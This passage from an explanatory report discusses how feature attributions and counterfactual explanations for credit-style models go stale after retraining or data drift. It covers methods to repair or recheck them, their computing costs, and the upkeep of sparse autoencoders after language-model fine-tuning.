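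Part of this variation is legitimate, because the networks also made different decisions. Black and colleagues compared 24 of the networks trained on the German data and found that, for 57% of the test applicants, at least two networks gave different answers. The figure for Taiwan was 8%. But they also prove that attributions can differ even when the decisions are identical. For any yes/no classifier, there is another that gives the same answer on every input but has almost any chosen gradients, except close to the decision boundary. Gradients that are perfectly faithful to one network can therefore be useless as a description of its replacement.

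One remedy is to combine several networks and average their attributions. Black and colleagues found that this made the attributions more consistent. They also let the combined model decline to answer when the vote was too close. With ten networks, no two combined models gave conflicting answers, but they declined for 29% of the German applicants and 4% of the Taiwanese. Ten networks also take about ten times as much computing to train and run as one.

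Training choices can also make a single model's attributions more stable. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), models with low curvature and strong weight decay (a penalty that keeps the model's weights small) retained more of their top features after retraining on shifted data. Low curvature also makes gradients more informative, as explained earlier. But the developer has to choose these settings before training, so they can't stabilize explanations of a model already in use.

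### Repairing old counterfactuals

Instead of replacing stale counterfactuals, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, tried to repair them. They used three artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and right answers changed gradually. The first 1,000 cases served to train a classifier and compute the counterfactuals. Another 2,000 cases then arrived in sequence and the classifier kept learning from them. After every ten cases, the repair program went through the counterfactuals:

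1. If the current model now gives the original case the desired answer, the program retires the counterfactual.
2. If the model rejects the counterfactual, or gives the desired answer a probability below 60%, the program chooses a direction in which to move it.
3. The program combines this direction with a pull back towards the original case and takes a short step.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the direction. The plausibility version moves towards nearby recent cases for which both the model's prediction and the true label are the desired answer. The validity version runs the model on random variations of the counterfactual and fits a linear surrogate, much as LIME does, to find the direction in which the probability of the desired answer rises. At every 60th repair step, it also moves counterfactuals that are still sound towards recent cases with the desired answer.

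If û is the chosen direction and r̂ is the direction back to the original case, both of length 1, the new counterfactual is

x′ + 0.05 · (2û + r̂) / ‖2û + r̂‖.

û has a weight of 2 because it often points almost directly away from the original case. With equal weights, û and the pull back toward the original case would nearly cancel out, which could keep a counterfactual on the wrong side of the boundary. In tests, equal weights left 15–21% of the counterfactuals invalid, while doubling the weight of û left less than 1% invalid.

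The table gives results for a decision tree that updates itself as data arrive. Each entry for a stream shows the share of counterfactuals valid at the end, followed by their average distance from the original cases:

| Treatment | Rotating Hyperplane | Sine | SEA | Schedule | Total seconds (Hyperplane, SEA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 35%, 0.58 | 71%, 0.53 | 99%, 0.67 | None | None |
| Repaired (plausibility) | 100%, 0.59 | 99%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.65 | 200 times | 2.4, 2.5 |
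| Repaired (validity) | 97%, 0.57 | 95%, 0.55 | 100%, 0.61 | 200 times | 2.8, 2.7 |
| Regenerated: nearest case | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.23 | 100%, 0.39 | 8 times | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Regenerated: Growing Spheres | 100%, 0.28 | 100%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.36 | 8 times | 2.7, 4.7 |
| Regenerated: RobX | 89%, 0.55 | 99%, 0.57 | 100%, 0.69 | Once | 8.4, 6.7 |

They didn't report running times for the Sine stream. Growing Spheres searches outwards from the original case until it finds the desired answer.

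The frozen counterfactuals came from RobX, whose counterfactuals remained valid after nearly every change in the benchmark above. Most of the frozen ones still failed on the Rotating Hyperplane stream, where the true boundary keeps turning. With logistic regression, the share still valid was consistently low, at 29% on average, while the decision tree's results varied widely between repetitions. Counterfactuals that survive one retraining on similar data can evidently still fail when drift continues.

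Kostrzewa and colleagues say that repair takes less computing time than repeated regeneration, which is true for RobX and Growing Spheres but not for the simplest method, finding the nearest case again. On the Hyperplane stream, that method took about 0.006 seconds, while one round of repairs took about 0.012. The nearest cases were also always valid and only about half as far from the originals as the repaired ones.

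The repaired counterfactuals also had more cases around them that actually had the desired outcome. On the same stream, these made up 87–91% of the recent cases around a repaired counterfactual, compared with 41% around a regenerated nearest case. This might matter to a bank that doesn't want to advise applicants to resemble borrowers who defaulted, though the applicants might prefer the regenerated case because it is closer to their own. So far the evidence comes only from artificial streams with few features.

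### What upkeep costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a lender has 100,000 counterfactuals on file and that finding each one takes 2,000 runs of the model. Recomputing them all for every new release takes 200 million runs. The lender could instead run the new model once on each stored counterfactual and recompute only those that fail. If 20% fail, the checks take 100,000 runs and the replacements 40 million, for a total of 40.1 million. At a thousandth of a second per run, one processor would need about 11 hours instead of 56.

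Checking first takes N(1 + pQ) runs instead of NQ, where N is the number of counterfactuals, Q is the query budget and p is the share that fail. The saving therefore depends mostly on p. At the average failure rates on HELOC, counterfactuals that require the smallest change would need about 96 million runs per release, and BetaRCE's would need about 4.5 million if each search also took 2,000 runs.

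A single model run shows whether a counterfactual still works, but not whether it is still the easiest option. If the lender lowers its income threshold from £45,000 to £40,000, advice to earn £45,000 still passes the check, but the target is £5,000 too high. Replacing failed advice does little for applicants who have already followed it. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which Rawal and colleagues think decision-makers should be able to do. This would need no extra model runs, but the lender would have to accept some applicants who don't qualify under its new model.

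Checking a stored attribution takes more computation than checking a stored counterfactual. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model and the new version approves only people with a high income and a clean record. According to Maria's stored counterfactual, a guarantor would have been enough for approval. Running the new model once on her application with a guarantor added returns a refusal, which shows that the counterfactual is out of date. Her stored attribution assigns −0.32 to the missing guarantor, but the correct score is now 0. Running the new model on her original application doesn't reveal this error, because the result is still a refusal.

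Removing the top-ranked features and running the model again isn't a reliable check either. Ozechi's old explanations did far better than random features on this test, and only the comparison with new explanations revealed the gap. A lender can reduce the computation by recomputing a random sample. At 2,000 runs each, 400 new attributions would take 800,000 runs and estimate the stale share to within about five percentage points, but they wouldn't identify which of the other 99,600 were stale.

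Surrogates are much easier to monitor. The bank already records its model's outputs for new applicants, so it can compare them with the surrogate's predictions without running the model again. This comparison detects a loss of fidelity from either data drift or retraining, although the bank needs to count disagreements on rare outputs separately.

It isn't clear how much of this work organisations do in practice. The experiments above used artificial or stored data, including some real credit, bail and fraud records. None followed explanations in a working bank or court, surveyed practitioners, or measured how often applicants acted on stale advice. The running times leave out staff time, the cost of contacting applicants again, and any legal review of changed reasons.

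Upkeep costs are even less certain for tools that read a large language model's activations. After fine-tuning, the owner of a sparse autoencoder may have to refit it to the new activations, relabel the features and check the labels. None of the drift and retraining studies above reports how much money or computing time this takes. Refitting may not always be necessary, since the natural language autoencoder described earlier told apart three fine-tuned copies of a model despite being trained only on the original. But naming three planted words is a much easier test than showing that thousands of feature labels are still correct. The owner could first measure how well the old autoencoder reconstructs the new activations. A large error would show that it needs refitting, but the labels would still need checking even if the error were small.
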